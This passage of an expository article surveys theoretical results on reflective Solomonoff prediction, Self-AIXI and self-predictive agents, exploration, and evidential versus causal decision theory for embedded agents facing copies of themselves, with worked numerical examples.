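On the odd bits, the two sets of forecasts are identical, so their penalties cancel. On the even bits, the comparison hypothesis is always right, so it has no penalty. The predictor's total penalty on the even bits is therefore at most the length of the hypothesis's description. If the description takes 50 bits, the predictor can give the copied bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 50 times. This bound holds for every choice of odd bits.

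**Random patterns.** A partial model may also specify a range of probabilities. Suppose that whenever the last bit was 1, the next bit is 1 with probability between 0.6 and 0.8, and that the model leaves all other bits open. Write dₜ for the distance between the predictor's forecast at step t and the permitted range, so that a forecast of 0.5 gives dₜ = 0.1 and a forecast of 0.7 gives dₜ = 0. Kusum proves that if the true source always stays within the range, then

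2 · E[Σ dₜ²] ≤ (K + C) · ln 2.

Here E is the expected value under the true source, K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the ranges, and C is a constant that does not depend on the model.

If K + C is 100, the right side is about 69.3, so the expected sum of the squared distances is at most 34.7. In expectation, the predictor therefore misses the range by more than 0.1 at most 3,466 times over an infinite sequence, and by more than 0.2 at most 866 times. The distance tends to zero with probability one.

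The proof uses a comparison hypothesis that moves each forecast to the nearest permitted value. For example, it changes 0.5 to 0.6. Since the true probability is at least 0.6, this change always reduces the expected penalty. The reduction is smallest when the true probability is exactly 0.6. Measured in natural logarithms, it is then

0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.0201,

which is just above 2dₜ² = 0.02. The total expected reduction cannot exceed 69.3, because the predictor dominates the comparison hypothesis. This limits how often the predictor can make such an error.

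If the permitted range is a single probability, the theorem shows that the reflective predictor learns random rules that cover only some of the bits. Kusum notes that it is still unknown whether the normalised version of ordinary Solomonoff induction learns such rules. In 2017, Vanessa Kosoy constructed a forecaster that learns a broader kind of partial model. Kusum's result covers only ranges of probabilities, but it applies to the reflective Solomonoff predictor itself and limits the total error.

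Kusum extends the theorem to forecasts about the next m bits, with an error bound that grows slightly faster than m. If the description length and constant still add up to 100 bits, the expected number of times an agent misses by more than 0.1 when forecasting an event over the next eight bits is at most about 28,600.

An agent can use a partial model that describes its percepts without predicting its actions. It can then learn how its environment responds even if something outside its list of universes, such as a person with a remote control, is choosing its actions. However, it learns how the environment responds only to the actions it actually takes.

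### Calibration on every sequence

A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 70% of the days for which it forecasts a 70% chance of rain. A. P. Dawid proved in 1982 that a Bayesian predictor is almost certain to be calibrated if the data come from the distribution it believes in. Kusum shows that the reflective predictor satisfies a form of calibration on every sequence of data.

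The forecasts in any range, such as 0.6 to 0.8, can be given weights that fall to zero at the two ends. The weights must change gradually because no program can determine whether a forecast lies exactly on a boundary. If the total weight grows without limit, the difference between the weighted frequency of 1s and the weighted average of the forecasts tends to zero.

The reason is that a persistent error would be an opportunity for another hypothesis. Suppose the predictor kept giving 1 a probability of 0.7 when only half of the bits were 1s. A comparison hypothesis could multiply the probability of 1 by 0.85 and the probability of 0 by 1.35, changing them from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.595 and 0.405. It would gain an average of

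(log₂ 0.85 + log₂ 1.35)/2 ≈ 0.099 bits

per forecast. If its description took 100 bits, this could continue for only about 1,000 forecasts, because the predictor can never fall more than 100 bits behind.

A calibrated forecaster may still miss obvious patterns. For example, a forecaster that always gives each bit a probability of 1/2 is calibrated on the repeating sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on. The reflective predictor does learn this pattern, but that follows from dominance, not from calibration.

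### What the forecasts contain

These proofs rely on the fact that the reflective predictor's list includes every hypothesis we can compute from its forecasts. Kusum asks whether the converse holds, meaning that every hypothesis on the list can be computed from the forecasts. It does hold for Kusum's modified predictor, which stores other hypotheses' probabilities in a few of its forecasts. Whether it holds for the standard predictor is an open question.

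Dominance alone does not guarantee the property. Kusum starts from any predictor that gives every finite sequence a positive probability and constructs a second distribution that no algorithm can compute from the predictor's forecasts. The construction takes an infinite sequence of bits that is uncomputable even with those forecasts and encodes the bits by doubling or halving the odds of a 1 after the same histories that the modified predictor uses, so the two distributions never differ by more than a factor of 2. But the second distribution may not be on the reflective predictor's list, so the example does not settle the question. Kusum also leaves open whether any dominating predictor on the list lacks the property.

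### A predictor that its own hypotheses consult

With a reflective oracle, programs query the oracle about one another, and the predictor is one of these programs. Meulemans and colleagues propose an alternative predictor, the reflective universal inductor, which the programs query directly. It predicts universes whose agents may use the inductor to make their predictions.

The inductor's forecasts depend on its hypotheses, and those hypotheses depend on its forecasts, so the two must be consistent. A toy example shows what this requires. Suppose a predictor has two hypotheses with equal weight. The first always outputs 1. The second draws a random bit from the predictor's own forecast and outputs the opposite. If the predictor gives 1 a probability of x, consistency requires

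x = 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × (1 − x),

so x = 2/3. The second hypothesis then outputs 1 with probability 1/3, and the average of 1 and 1/3 is indeed 2/3.

If the second hypothesis could test the forecast exactly, outputting 1 if x is below 3/4 and 0 otherwise, no value of x would be consistent. If x were below 3/4, both hypotheses would output 1, so x would have to be 1. If x were 3/4 or more, the second hypothesis would output 0, so x would have to be 1/2. Any predictor that its own hypotheses can consult must therefore prevent such exact tests, as a reflective oracle does.

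Meulemans and colleagues prove that a reflective universal inductor exists. They use it and reflective oracles to build agents whose joint mixtures cover all computable universes and universes that contain agents of the same kind. Such agents have a grain of truth about themselves and one another, so their on-policy predictions converge.

The inductor still relies on the assumption that agents share something. Agents that all use it as their predictive model also share its prior, whereas agents with a common reflective oracle can have different priors.

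## Acting well when unsure of one's own future actions

An agent that has learned to predict its own actions can use those predictions instead of a plan. AIXI values an action by assuming that it will choose optimally at every later step, so it must search all possible continuations. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) replaces this search with the agent's predictions of its own behavior. Its agent, Self-AIXI, picks the current action that would be best if it later acted as its self-model predicts. The idea comes from game-playing programs such as MuZero, which search a few moves ahead and train a network to predict what the search will recommend.

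### One choice, then a forecast

Let ψ be the agent's mixture over environments and ζ its mixture over policies. Self-AIXI takes the action a with the highest value Q(h, a), where

Q(h, a) = Σ ψ(e | h, a) · [(1 − γ) r + γ V(h, a, e)], summed over percepts e with reward r

V(h) = Σ ζ(a | h) · Q(h, a), summed over actions a.

AIXI uses the first line too, but its V(h) is the largest of the values Q(h, a) instead of their average under ζ.

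For example, suppose an agent repeats a two-step task and cares only about the current round. It can take a safe reward of 0.4 or open a box with two buttons inside. The left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives nothing. A full planner values the box at 1, because it will press the left button. Self-AIXI's self-model starts by giving each button a probability of 1/2, so Self-AIXI values the box at 0.5, which is still enough for it to open the box. With only one choice left, it compares 1 with 0 and presses the left button. If the self-model follows Laplace's rule, after ten rounds it has learned from the agent's own behaviour to give the left button a probability of 11/12, which raises the value of the box to about 0.92, close to the planner's value.

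Catt and colleagues also compared computable approximations of the two agents in five small environments. The Self-AIXI approximation did better in three and equally well in the other two.

The self-model can learn to predict the agent only if ζ covers the agent's own policy. Wyeth and colleagues ensure this by taking ζ to be the dominating policy for a reflective oracle. A program with access to the oracle can estimate Q and choose the best action, so ζ covers the agent's policy.

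Their first theorem applies to any ψ whose predictions an ordinary program can estimate, so ψ cannot be a mixture over all estimable environments. In their second theorem, the environments use the same oracle as the agent, and ψ covers every environment that a program with that oracle can generate.

### Sink or swim

The box example turned out well because an estimate of 0.5 was still above the safe reward. Wyeth describes a case, suggested by a forum user called Diffractor, in which doubt keeps the agent from ever finding out what it would do. The agent lives on one island but would rather live on another. It swims very well, but once in the water it could choose to sink and drown.

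Suppose the agent earns 0.5 per step on its own island. Jumping in takes one step and earns nothing. At the next step the agent either swims and earns 1 per step from then on, or sinks and earns nothing more. With γ = 0.9, jumping and swimming is worth 0.9 and staying is worth 0.5, so a full planner jumps.

Self-AIXI values the jump at 0.9 times the probability that it will swim. If its self-model gives swimming a probability of 1/2, the jump is worth 0.45 and the agent stays. It would jump only if that probability were above 5/9.

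The doubt is unfounded. In the water, the agent would compare 1 for swimming with 0 for sinking and would swim, but it never enters the water. Each step on the island confirms that it stays and earns 0.5, but gives no evidence about what it would do after a jump. The agent loses 0.4 of value forever even though its on-policy predictions are perfect.

The result can depend on whether the agent updates its self-model on the action it is considering. Suppose ζ contains two policies with equal weight. The bold policy jumps with probability 0.9 and then swims, while the timid policy jumps with probability 0.1 and then sinks. With the current weights, the agent expects to swim with probability 1/2, so it stays. If it first conditions on jumping, the bold policy's weight rises to 0.9 and the jump is worth 0.81, so it jumps. One of Catt and colleagues' formulas for Q uses the weights from before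 the action. Wyeth and colleagues regard this as a mistake because it conflicts with the rest of that paper, and they define Self-AIXI with the updated weights. Updating helps the agent here only because the policy that is more likely to jump is also the one that swims.

### The off-policy conditions

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI, but only under a condition that excludes cases like sink or swim. They call it being "sensible off-policy", and Wyeth calls it "reasonable off-policy". Let G(h) be the value of the best plan after history h minus the value V(h) of continuing as the self-model predicts. The condition requires a number α, with γ(1 + α) below 1, such that from some time on

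E[max over a of Σ ψ(e | h, a) · G(h, a, e)] ≤ (1 + α) · E[G(h, a, e)].

On the right, the agent's own policy chooses a. So the gap after the worst possible action can be only slightly larger, on average, than the gap after the action the agent takes.

The proof begins with a smaller gap, β, between the value of the best current action and V(h). As the self-model learns to predict the agent's choices, β tends to zero. The full gap G is at most β plus γ times the gap after the worst next action. The condition limits the gap after that action to (1 + α) times the gap after the agent's own action. Applying both bounds at every step gives an expected gap of at most β/(1 − γ(1 + α)). For γ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, this is about 18β, so the expected gap tends to zero as β does.

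In sink or swim, β is already zero because the agent expects to stay and staying looks best. The gap is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 on the island and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 in the water. The ratio of the water gap to the island gap is 1.25, which is too high to meet the condition that it be below 1/0.9, or about 1.11.

If the self-model assigns probability s to swimming, the gap in the water is 1 − s. The condition holds on the island exactly when 1 − s < 0.4/0.9, or s > 5/9. The agent prefers to jump under exactly the same condition on s, so in this example the condition amounts to assuming that the agent chooses correctly. Wyeth objects that the condition "essentially assumes the conclusion", because it builds in the knowledge that the agent will swim if it jumps. Wyeth and colleagues add that nobody had shown the condition to hold for any combination of policy and environment classes.

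If the condition holds and ζ covers the agent's policy, Catt and colleagues' theorem states that the expected gap between Self-AIXI's value and AIXI's, both measured by Self-AIXI's beliefs, tends to zero in every environment in the class. Extending this to the rewards the agents would actually receive requires another off-policy assumption, that ψ also correctly predicts what would happen if AIXI took over after the histories Self-AIXI produces.

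Meulemans and colleagues adapt the result to agents with a joint mixture over universes. Their "sensibly off-policy" condition is the same inequality, with the joint mixture in place of ψ and ζ, so the same objection applies. They prove their theorem for several agents at once. If this condition and some dominance conditions hold, then with probability tending to one, every agent's policy is nearly optimal by its own beliefs and those beliefs are nearly correct along the actual history.

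### Planning several steps ahead

A planner can choose several actions itself before relying on its self-model. Meulemans and colleagues define the value used by a k-step planner as

Qᵏ(h, a) = Σ ρ(e | h, a) · [(1 − γ) r + γ · max over b of Qᵏ⁻¹(h, a, e, b)],

where ρ is the joint mixture and Q¹ is the one-step value, with later actions predicted by ρ. Even a one-step planner takes the distant future into account, since Q¹ includes all later rewards.

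Intuitively, a short search should be enough. Once the self-model has learned to predict the choices of a k-step planner, searching k steps ahead of those predictions is like searching 2k steps ahead, and the effective depth keeps growing as the self-model learns to predict the new choices. In the sink or swim example, a two-step planner jumps because it chooses to swim when evaluating the jump.

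Any fixed k fails if the delay is longer. Meulemans and colleagues prove this with an environment in which the agent presses "up" or "down". Pressing up earns R each time until the agent first presses down. Pressing down earns 1 if the previous k actions were also down, and otherwise nothing. With k = 5, γ = 0.9 and R = 0.55, the best plan is to press down forever. This earns nothing for five steps and 1 per step after that, for a value of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

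When a five-step planner considers pressing down five times, its self-model predicts that it will press up next, which would earn nothing. Even if every later step earned 1, the plan would be worth at most 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, so the planner presses up. It keeps pressing up forever and earns 0.55 per step, while the full planner eventually earns 1.

The agent in this proof has a grain of truth and knows its environment almost perfectly from the start. Its mistake comes from a simplicity prior that gives "always press up" a very short description. This result disproves a conjecture by Catt and colleagues that their condition fails only for exotic classes, since the class here contains every universe that a program can generate. But Meulemans and colleagues build the universal machine that defines simplicity specifically for this proof, so the theorem does not show that every universal machine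 gives the agent such a habit.

A planner can avoid the off-policy condition by looking further ahead as time passes, because discounting makes rewards beyond that point negligible. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the number of steps it looks ahead, k, grows without limit and its calculation errors shrink to zero, its policy becomes nearly optimal by its own beliefs. Those beliefs may still be wrong about actions it never takes.

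### A theorem about self-trust

Wyeth proposed a more transparent assumption in 2025, which is that the agent is nearly certain that it will keep choosing as it does now. Let μ be the true universe, which combines a deterministic environment with the agent's own one-step policy. The proposed theorem states that for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, if

ρ(x) ≥ (1 − δ) · μ(x) for every history x,

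then the agent's policy is within ε of optimal. The motivation is the case δ = 0. If the agent evaluates every action, including those it rejects, by correctly predicting its own later choices, then no single change to its policy would be an improvement. With discounted rewards, such a policy is optimal. Wyeth expected that a small amount of doubt would do only a small amount of damage.

An edit to the post now marks the theorem as broken. The proof was meant to show that the agent never badly underestimates an action, by replacing the value of its later behaviour with the value of the best action at each step. But the assumption limits the agent's errors only along histories that its own policy produces, so its estimates may be far too low after any other action. Wyeth suggests that cooperative oracles, which would select a favourable reflective oracle, might repair the proof, but doubts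 that the theorem is true as stated.

The sink-or-swim example supports this doubt. Suppose ρ gives a weight of 0.999 to the true universe, in which the agent always stays but would swim if it jumped, and 0.001 to a universe in which the agent jumps with probability 1/2 at each step and then nearly always sinks. The condition holds with δ = 0.001. As with the two corridors, conditioning on jumping rules out the true universe, because the agent never jumps there. The agent therefore expects to sink if it jumps, so it stays, and making δ smaller doesn't change this.

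### The five-and-ten problem

The same difficulty arises even when the agent has no later actions to predict. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. If it is certain that it will take the five, then "if I take the ten, I get nothing" is true in ordinary logic, because its first half is false. An agent that acts on this statement takes the five, which confirms its certainty. Conditional probability doesn't avoid the problem, because calculating the expected value of taking the ten means dividing by the probability of taking it, which is zero.

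Giving every action a positive probability, called a grain of uncertainty, avoids the division by zero but does not guarantee a sensible answer. Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.999 to a universe in which both bills are real and it takes the ten with probability one in a million. In the only other universe it considers, the ten is counterfeit and the agent takes it half the time. Conditional on taking the ten, the first universe has a probability of only about 0.002, so the agent values the ten at about 2 cents and takes the five.

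Self-AIXI avoids this mistake because it uses separate mixtures. Its actions do not change its beliefs about environments, so it values the ten at $9.99. It can still be wrong about its own later actions, as in sink or swim.

Forced exploration helps with both problems. If the agent in the first universe picks a bill at random 10% of the time, it takes the ten with probability at least 0.05. Conditioning on taking the ten then gives that universe a weight of about 0.99, so the expected value of taking the ten is about $9.90.

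*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proves that a version of Self-AIXI with exploration converges without any off-policy condition. This version chooses an action uniformly at random with a small probability τ, and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q. With n actions, each action has a probability of at least τ/n, and any sequence of m actions at least (τ/n)ᵐ. For τ = 0.1, two actions and a three-step plan, that minimum is 1 in 8,000. An error in predicting what would follow the plan therefore causes an on-policy error at least about 1/8,000 as large. The on-policy error tends to zero, so the error about the plan does too.

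If the agent has a grain of truth, it therefore learns the value of every plan of any fixed length, and with probability one it ends up within some ε of the best possible value in the true environment. Random actions keep ε above zero. In Kim and Lee's argument, they eventually reduce the value by at most 2τ/(1 − γ), which is 0.02 for τ = 0.001 and γ = 0.9. The result does not repair Wyeth's theorem, because it relies on exploration instead of self-trust.

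Some experiments are dangerous. With τ = 0.1, the agent in sink or swim jumps by chance about once every 20 steps, and in the water it sinks by chance with probability 0.05. As with Thompson sampling, the theorem does not count drowning as a failure, because no policy could do better after the agent has drowned.

Kim and Lee's main agent, AIQI, predicts its total discounted reward after each possible action, without separate models of itself or its environment. Apart from random exploration, it takes the action with the highest predicted reward. It achieves the same kind of near-optimality, but only when its own choices produce the history it learns from. If another policy produced that history, AIQI estimates the reward each action would bring if that policy made all the later choices, so it may choose badly.

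### When the doubt is justified

An agent's doubts about its own future actions may also be correct. Wyeth gives the example, suggested by Samuel Alexander, of a robot cleaning up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its memory and make it misbehave. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 0.5 for working in the corridor. In a radioactive room, it receives 1 if it cleans properly and 0 if it misbehaves. It misbehaves on 60% of visits, so its expected reward for entering the room is 0.4.

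AIXI would keep going back into the room. Its history shows that cleaning earns 1 and misbehaving earns 0, so it plans to enter and clean, and values this plan at 1. It cannot represent the possibility that it will not carry out the plan. A one-step planner with a self-model learns from its visits that it often misbehaves in the room, so it values entering at 0.4 and stays in the corridor.

Wyeth represents the damage with a corruption function, which takes the agent's intended action and the history and returns the action that actually occurs. If programs with the oracle can compute all three of the corruption function, the agent's policy, and the environment, then the joint mixture includes the resulting universe and the agent's on-policy predictions converge. If every action also keeps at least some fixed probability of occurring, the agent's estimate of each action's value converges to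 the true value, which includes the effects of later corruption.

This works well if the agent has no control at all, because its choice then makes no difference. It also works well if there is a small, uniform chance that another action replaces the intended one, because intending the best action is still best. But if the corruption always swaps two actions, the agent intends the one it wants and gets the other. Wyeth and Hutter had earlier proposed a variant of AIXI that handles such swaps by working out which actions it really took.

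In sink or swim, the agent should ignore its self-model, and in the radioactive room it should trust it. A planner that chooses more of its future actions itself does better in the first case and worse in the second:

| Planner | Actions it chooses itself | Sink or swim | Radioactive room |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | The current one | May never jump | Learns to stay out |
| k-step, with k at least 2 | The next k | Jumps | Keeps going in |
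| Growing horizon | More and more | Jumps | Keeps going in |
| Full | All | Jumps | Keeps going in |
| One-step with exploration | The current one, except when exploring | Jumps, and learns that it swims if it can practise | Mostly stays out |

Wyeth sees an inherent trade-off here, since an agent that planned its whole sequence of actions would trust itself but could not reason about corruption. A growing horizon has the same drawback because it reduces the self-model's influence to nothing. This removes the need for an off-policy condition, but also the robot's only means of predicting that it will misbehave. In both cases, exploration lets a one-step planner test its doubts, provided the agent survives the tests.

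## Copies of the agent in its environment, and actions as evidence

When an environment contains a copy of the agent, the agent's self-model also predicts the copy. Anything the agent learns about its own policy, including what it learns by making a choice, is therefore evidence about the copy. The strength of this evidence depends on how alike the two agents are and whether they face the same situation.

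### Kinds of copy

Two runs of a deterministic program on the same input give the same output. If an agent knows it faces a copy running the same deterministic program on the same input, it can infer the copy's choice from its own with certainty, even if it has never seen the copy act. Copies that share a reflective oracle also make the same choice if one action is strictly better. At an exact tie, the oracle answers each copy separately, so their choices may differ.

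Now suppose the copy tosses its own coins. If the agent knows that its program cooperates with probability 0.9, it learns nothing from its own choice about how the copy's coins will land. But its choice is evidence about the policy they share if it doesn't already know that policy. For example, suppose the agent considers it equally likely that the program cooperates with probability 0.9 or 0.1. If the agent cooperates, the probability that the program is the more cooperative one rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the copy cooperates with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the agent defects, the same calculation gives the copy a 0.18 probability of cooperating.

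A copy may also receive a different input, such as a screen that reads "player 2" instead of "player 1". The agent's choice shows how the program responds to one screen. It is evidence about the copy's choice only to the extent that the agent expects the program to ignore the difference.

Two agents can also be similar without being copies. Meulemans and colleagues call this functional similarity and say it can arise because the agents have a common origin, like AI systems built from the same base model or organisms that share genes, or because they separately reached similar solutions to the same problem. One agent's choice is then evidence about the parts of the decision procedure they share.

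We can compare these cases with a single number, c. It is the probability that the other agent cooperates given that this one cooperates, minus the probability that the other cooperates given that this one defects. If both agents are equally likely to cooperate overall, c is the ordinary correlation between their choices.

| Other agent | Example | c |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy, same input | Deterministic program on a second machine | 1 |
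| Copy with its own coins, known policy | Both cooperate with probability 0.9 | 0 |
| Copy with its own coins, unknown policy | Both cooperate with probability 0.9, or both with 0.1 | 0.64 |
| Copy with a different input | Program ignores the difference with probability 0.7; otherwise the responses are unrelated | 0.7 |
| Similar agent | Same deciding routine with probability 0.4; otherwise the choices are unrelated | 0.4 |

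### The Prisoner's Dilemma between twins

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, cooperating costs a player 1/3 whatever the other player does, and the other player's cooperation is worth 2/3. Let p be the probability that the other player cooperates if the agent cooperates, and let r be the probability if the agent defects. An agent that conditions on its own action expects 2p/3 from cooperating and 1/3 + 2r/3 from defecting. Since p − r = c, the difference is

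2c/3 − 1/3.

Cooperation is therefore better when c is greater than 1/2. Only the difference between p and r matters, so the threshold is the same whether the other player usually cooperates or usually defects. In the table, the agent should cooperate with the exact copy, the copy with the unknown policy and the copy with a different input. It should defect against the similar agent and the copy whose policy it knows.

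The causal calculation holds the other player's action fixed, which is the same as setting c to 0, so under this calculation cooperating is always 1/3 worse, even against an exact copy.

An agent with a reflective oracle can make either comparison. It uses a program that outputs "cooperate" with a probability of one half plus half the difference in expected utility between cooperating and defecting. Here that probability is (1 + c)/3. When c = 0, it is 1/3, which makes causal oracle agents defect. For exact copies, c = 1 and the probability is 2/3, so the oracle must answer "cooperate" to both copies.

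### The dispute between evidential and causal theorists

Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news to learn one had taken. Meulemans and colleagues defend it for agents that are part of their world. They accept the causal method, which treats an action as an intervention, for an agent outside the system it models, because its action does change the system's usual course from outside. An embedded agent's deliberation is part of the universe's usual course, and nothing intervenes from outside. If such an agent treats its action as an intervention, it ignores evidence and may predict badly. For example, a causal agent that expects its twin to defect calculates that cooperating would earn nothing, although exact copies never end up with one cooperating and the other defecting.

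Causal theorists reply that the agent's choice has no effect on the twin, so defecting earns 1/3 more whatever the twin does. The causal theorist David Lewis objected in 1981 that the evidential theory recommends choosing actions because they would be good news about things the agent cannot control. Twins who cooperate end up richer, but on the causal view this does not show that defecting was a mistake. The defector's twin was going to defect, so the agent could get only 0 by cooperating or 1/3 by defecting.

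Lewis argued in 1979 that the twins' situation is a form of Newcomb's problem. In that problem, an accurate predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will leave behind a thousand dollars in an open one. A twin can serve as the predictor, because its choice shows what the agent will do.

Causal theorists also point to correlations that an agent clearly should ignore. Suppose a gene causes both a liking for some harmless food and a fatal disease. Eating the food is evidence of the gene, but avoiding it does not remove the gene. Evidential theorists often answer that the agent can already notice its liking for the food, so eating it provides no further evidence about the gene. But in the twins' case, if the agent already knows its own policy well enough, its choice likewise provides no further evidence about the twin. The argument for cooperating then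 fails unless the two choices are linked even once the policy is known.

The two sides disagree about which probabilities should guide the program once it is running. They can still agree on every payoff and every conditional probability. They can also agree that a programmer who writes one program for both machines should make it cooperate, since the programmer's decision does affect both.

Functional decision theory, developed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has the agent choose the output of its decision procedure as a programmer would, as though setting that output everywhere the procedure runs. This requires defining what would have happened if a deterministic procedure had given a different output, which is difficult. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this problem by making the agent uncertain about which program it is. When the agent considers an action, it then works out which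 universes are consistent with that action.

### How an action changes beliefs about other agents

An embedded Bayesian agent uses a joint mixture over universes, so its own action changes their weights before the next percept arrives. In a repeated game, each universe consists of one policy for every player, and the players act independently given the history. No universe contains a causal link between simultaneous actions, and any correlation between them comes from the agent's uncertainty about which universe it is in.

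It might seem that we could split each universe into a policy and an environment, keep the weights, and give the environments to a dualistic agent. The paper has a counterexample with two universes that have equal weight. In the first, the agent takes action a₀ with probability 1 − ε and, independently, percept e₀ arrives with probability 1 − ε. In the second, both probabilities are ε. After a₀, the joint mixture gives e₀ a probability of

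(1 − ε)² + ε² = 1 − 2ε(1 − ε).

The mixture of the two environments gives it (1 − ε)/2 + ε/2 = 1/2, whatever the agent does.

If a₀ means that the agent cooperates and e₀ means that the other player does, this is the case of the copy with the unknown policy. With ε = 0.1, the joint mixture predicts that the other player cooperates with probability 0.82 after the agent cooperates and 0.18 after it defects. The split mixture predicts 0.5 in both cases, so c falls from 0.64 to 0 and the agent defects. Splitting preserves how percepts depend on actions in each universe, but loses the information about which policies occur with which environments.

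We can measure this information in bits. For a universe λ made up of policy π and environment ν, the degree of functional similarity is

S = log₂ [w(λ) / (w(π) · w(ν))],

where w(π) is the total weight of the universes with that policy, and w(ν) is the total weight of those with that environment. In the counterexample, all three weights are 1/2, so S is 1 bit. If S is 0 for every universe, the agent's beliefs about itself and its environment are independent, and Meulemans and colleagues prove that it behaves exactly like a dualistic agent.

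Similarity can also improve predictions. The usual bound on the total penalty is log₂(1/w(λ)) for the joint mixture and S bits more for separate mixtures with the same marginal weights. In the counterexample, these bounds are 1 and 2 bits. They are only upper limits, and two mixtures can make identical predictions even when S is large. But the joint mixture never does worse than the separate ones on average over universes drawn from the agent's prior.

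A dualistic agent can still imitate an embedded one if the only environment on its list is the joint mixture's environment model. The two agents would then have the same best responses, but the dualistic agent would be certain about its environment and have nothing to explore.

A dualistic agent's list of possible environments could also include one that copies the agent's current action. Meulemans and colleagues show that a dualistic agent with this hypothesis can learn to cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma under exactly the same condition as an embedded agent. It cooperates because it falsely believes that its action causes the other player to cooperate. Wyeth's comparison of joint and separate mixtures implies that, with a reflective oracle, the dualistic agent's list already includes environments that respond to its actions as a joint mixture would predict.

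### Why a simplicity prior favours similar agents

A program that runs one agent twice can be much shorter than a program that runs two unrelated agents. Suppose each agent takes 100 bits to describe, and ignore the code that connects them. A universe with two copies then has a weight of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, while a universe with two particular unrelated agents has a weight of about 2⁻²⁰⁰. More generally, the degree of similarity is roughly

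K(π) + K(ν) − K(λ),

the number of bits saved by describing the policy and environment together.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that, for every universal machine and every oracle, Solomonoff's prior connects policies with environments, and some policy-environment pairs have arbitrarily high similarity. They build the pairs in the proof to share a large component. A more general version of the theorem covers any program templates with replaceable parts, provided that another program can determine what those parts do from the behaviour of the whole.

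An agent with a simplicity prior starts out giving substantial weight to the other player being a copy, but falls short of near certainty. The copy is far more probable than any particular unrelated agent of the same complexity, but there may be close to 2¹⁰⁰ such agents, with a combined weight comparable to the copy's. How much weight the copy hypothesis gets depends on the choice of universal machine.

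### Embedded equilibria

If twin agents cooperate because each treats its own choice as evidence of the other's, neither expects to gain by changing its action, but they are not in a Nash equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues define new equilibria for such cases, partly based on the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's dependency equilibrium.

A subjective embedded equilibrium consists of a policy and a joint mixture for each agent. It has two conditions:

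- Each agent's policy is a best response to its own mixture, where the agent conditions on each action it considers.
- Each agent's mixture gives the correct probabilities for the histories that the agents actually produce.

In the approximate version, the mixture's probability for any event may be wrong by up to ε.

The first condition requires predictions for actions that the agent never takes. Conditional probability does not define these predictions, so the paper obtains them as limits. For the twins, one sequence of beliefs assigns probability 1 − δ to both cooperating and δ to both defecting. As δ tends to 0, the agent becomes certain that both will cooperate, but at every stage it predicts that its twin would defect if the agent defected. Cooperating is therefore the best response. Both twins do cooperate, so nothing contradicts their beliefs.

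An embedded equilibrium requires the agents to agree about the consequences of actions they never take. The agents all know one another's policies and share one distribution over the universes they consider possible. Each agent uses the true probabilities to evaluate actions it sometimes takes, and the shared distribution to evaluate the others. If that distribution includes only universes in which the twins act alike, mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium. If it holds each player's policy fixed while the other deviates, the definition reduces to Nash equilibrium, and the twins must defect. Whoever describes the situation chooses the distribution, because the definition doesn't specify one.

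These equilibria differ from Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium, in which a device sends each player a private recommendation. The recommendations may be correlated, but a player who ignores one still assumes that the others will follow theirs. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is therefore never a correlated equilibrium.

The main convergence theorem makes the following assumptions:

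- The players repeat one game forever, know their own payoffs and see all past actions.
- Each player's joint mixture dominates the true universe, which includes that player's own policy.
- Each mixture gives every finite history a positive probability.
- Each player follows a best response to its mixture.

Then, for every ε > 0, there is a time after which, with probability greater than 1 − ε, the players are in an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium for the rest of the game. If all the players have the same mixture, their play also comes within ε of the play in an approximate embedded equilibrium.

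In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, subjective embedded equilibrium still rules out being exploited, because a player who cooperates with a defector earns 0 and knows that defecting would earn at least 1/3. But when players do not know how rewards depend on actions, every combination of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs, since each player may have a dogmatic prior. Meulemans and colleagues warn that evidential reasoning could make this problem worse, because an agent may take departing from its policy as evidence that it lives in a bad universe.

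### Whether cooperation survives learning

The same paper gives an example in which two copies of an agent do not know that they are copies. They play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, care only about the current round, and break ties the same way. Each assigns prior probability α to the hypothesis that the other player has the same deterministic policy, and 1 − α to the hypothesis that the other player's policy is drawn independently from the same prior over policies.

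Let m be the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy would have produced one player's actions so far. As long as the players' actions have matched, Bayes' rule gives

c = α / (α + (1 − α)m).

This is also the current probability that the other player is a copy, so the agent cooperates once it considers this more likely than not. At the start, m is 1 and c is α. If α is 0.1 and m halves in each of the first four rounds, the agents behave as follows:

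| Rounds completed | m | c | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | defect |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.18 | defect |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.31 | defect |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.47 | defect |
| 4 | 1/16 | 0.64 | cooperate |

Each matching action is evidence for the copy hypothesis, because an unrelated player could match only by chance. After the fourth round, m cannot rise, so both players cooperate forever.

Cooperation may also never start. If the policy "always defect" has a prior weight of 0.2, then m never falls below 0.2 while the players are defecting, and c never rises above 0.36. A simplicity prior gives substantial weight to the copy hypothesis, but also to "always defect", which is about as simple as a policy can be.

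The correlation can also disappear with experience. In the mixture of two universes where both players cooperate with probability 0.9 or both with probability 0.1, c is 0.64 before the first round. If both players cooperate once, the weight of the first universe rises to about 0.988 and c falls to about 0.08. The agent now almost knows the shared policy, so its next choice is only weak evidence about the other player's. This mixture has no grain of truth, because neither universe describes an agent that plays best responses, but the effect is general. If an agent with a grain of truth keeps taking each action with at least some fixed probability, its predictions conditional on each action converge to the truth. Simultaneous actions in the true universe are independent given the history, so c tends to 0.

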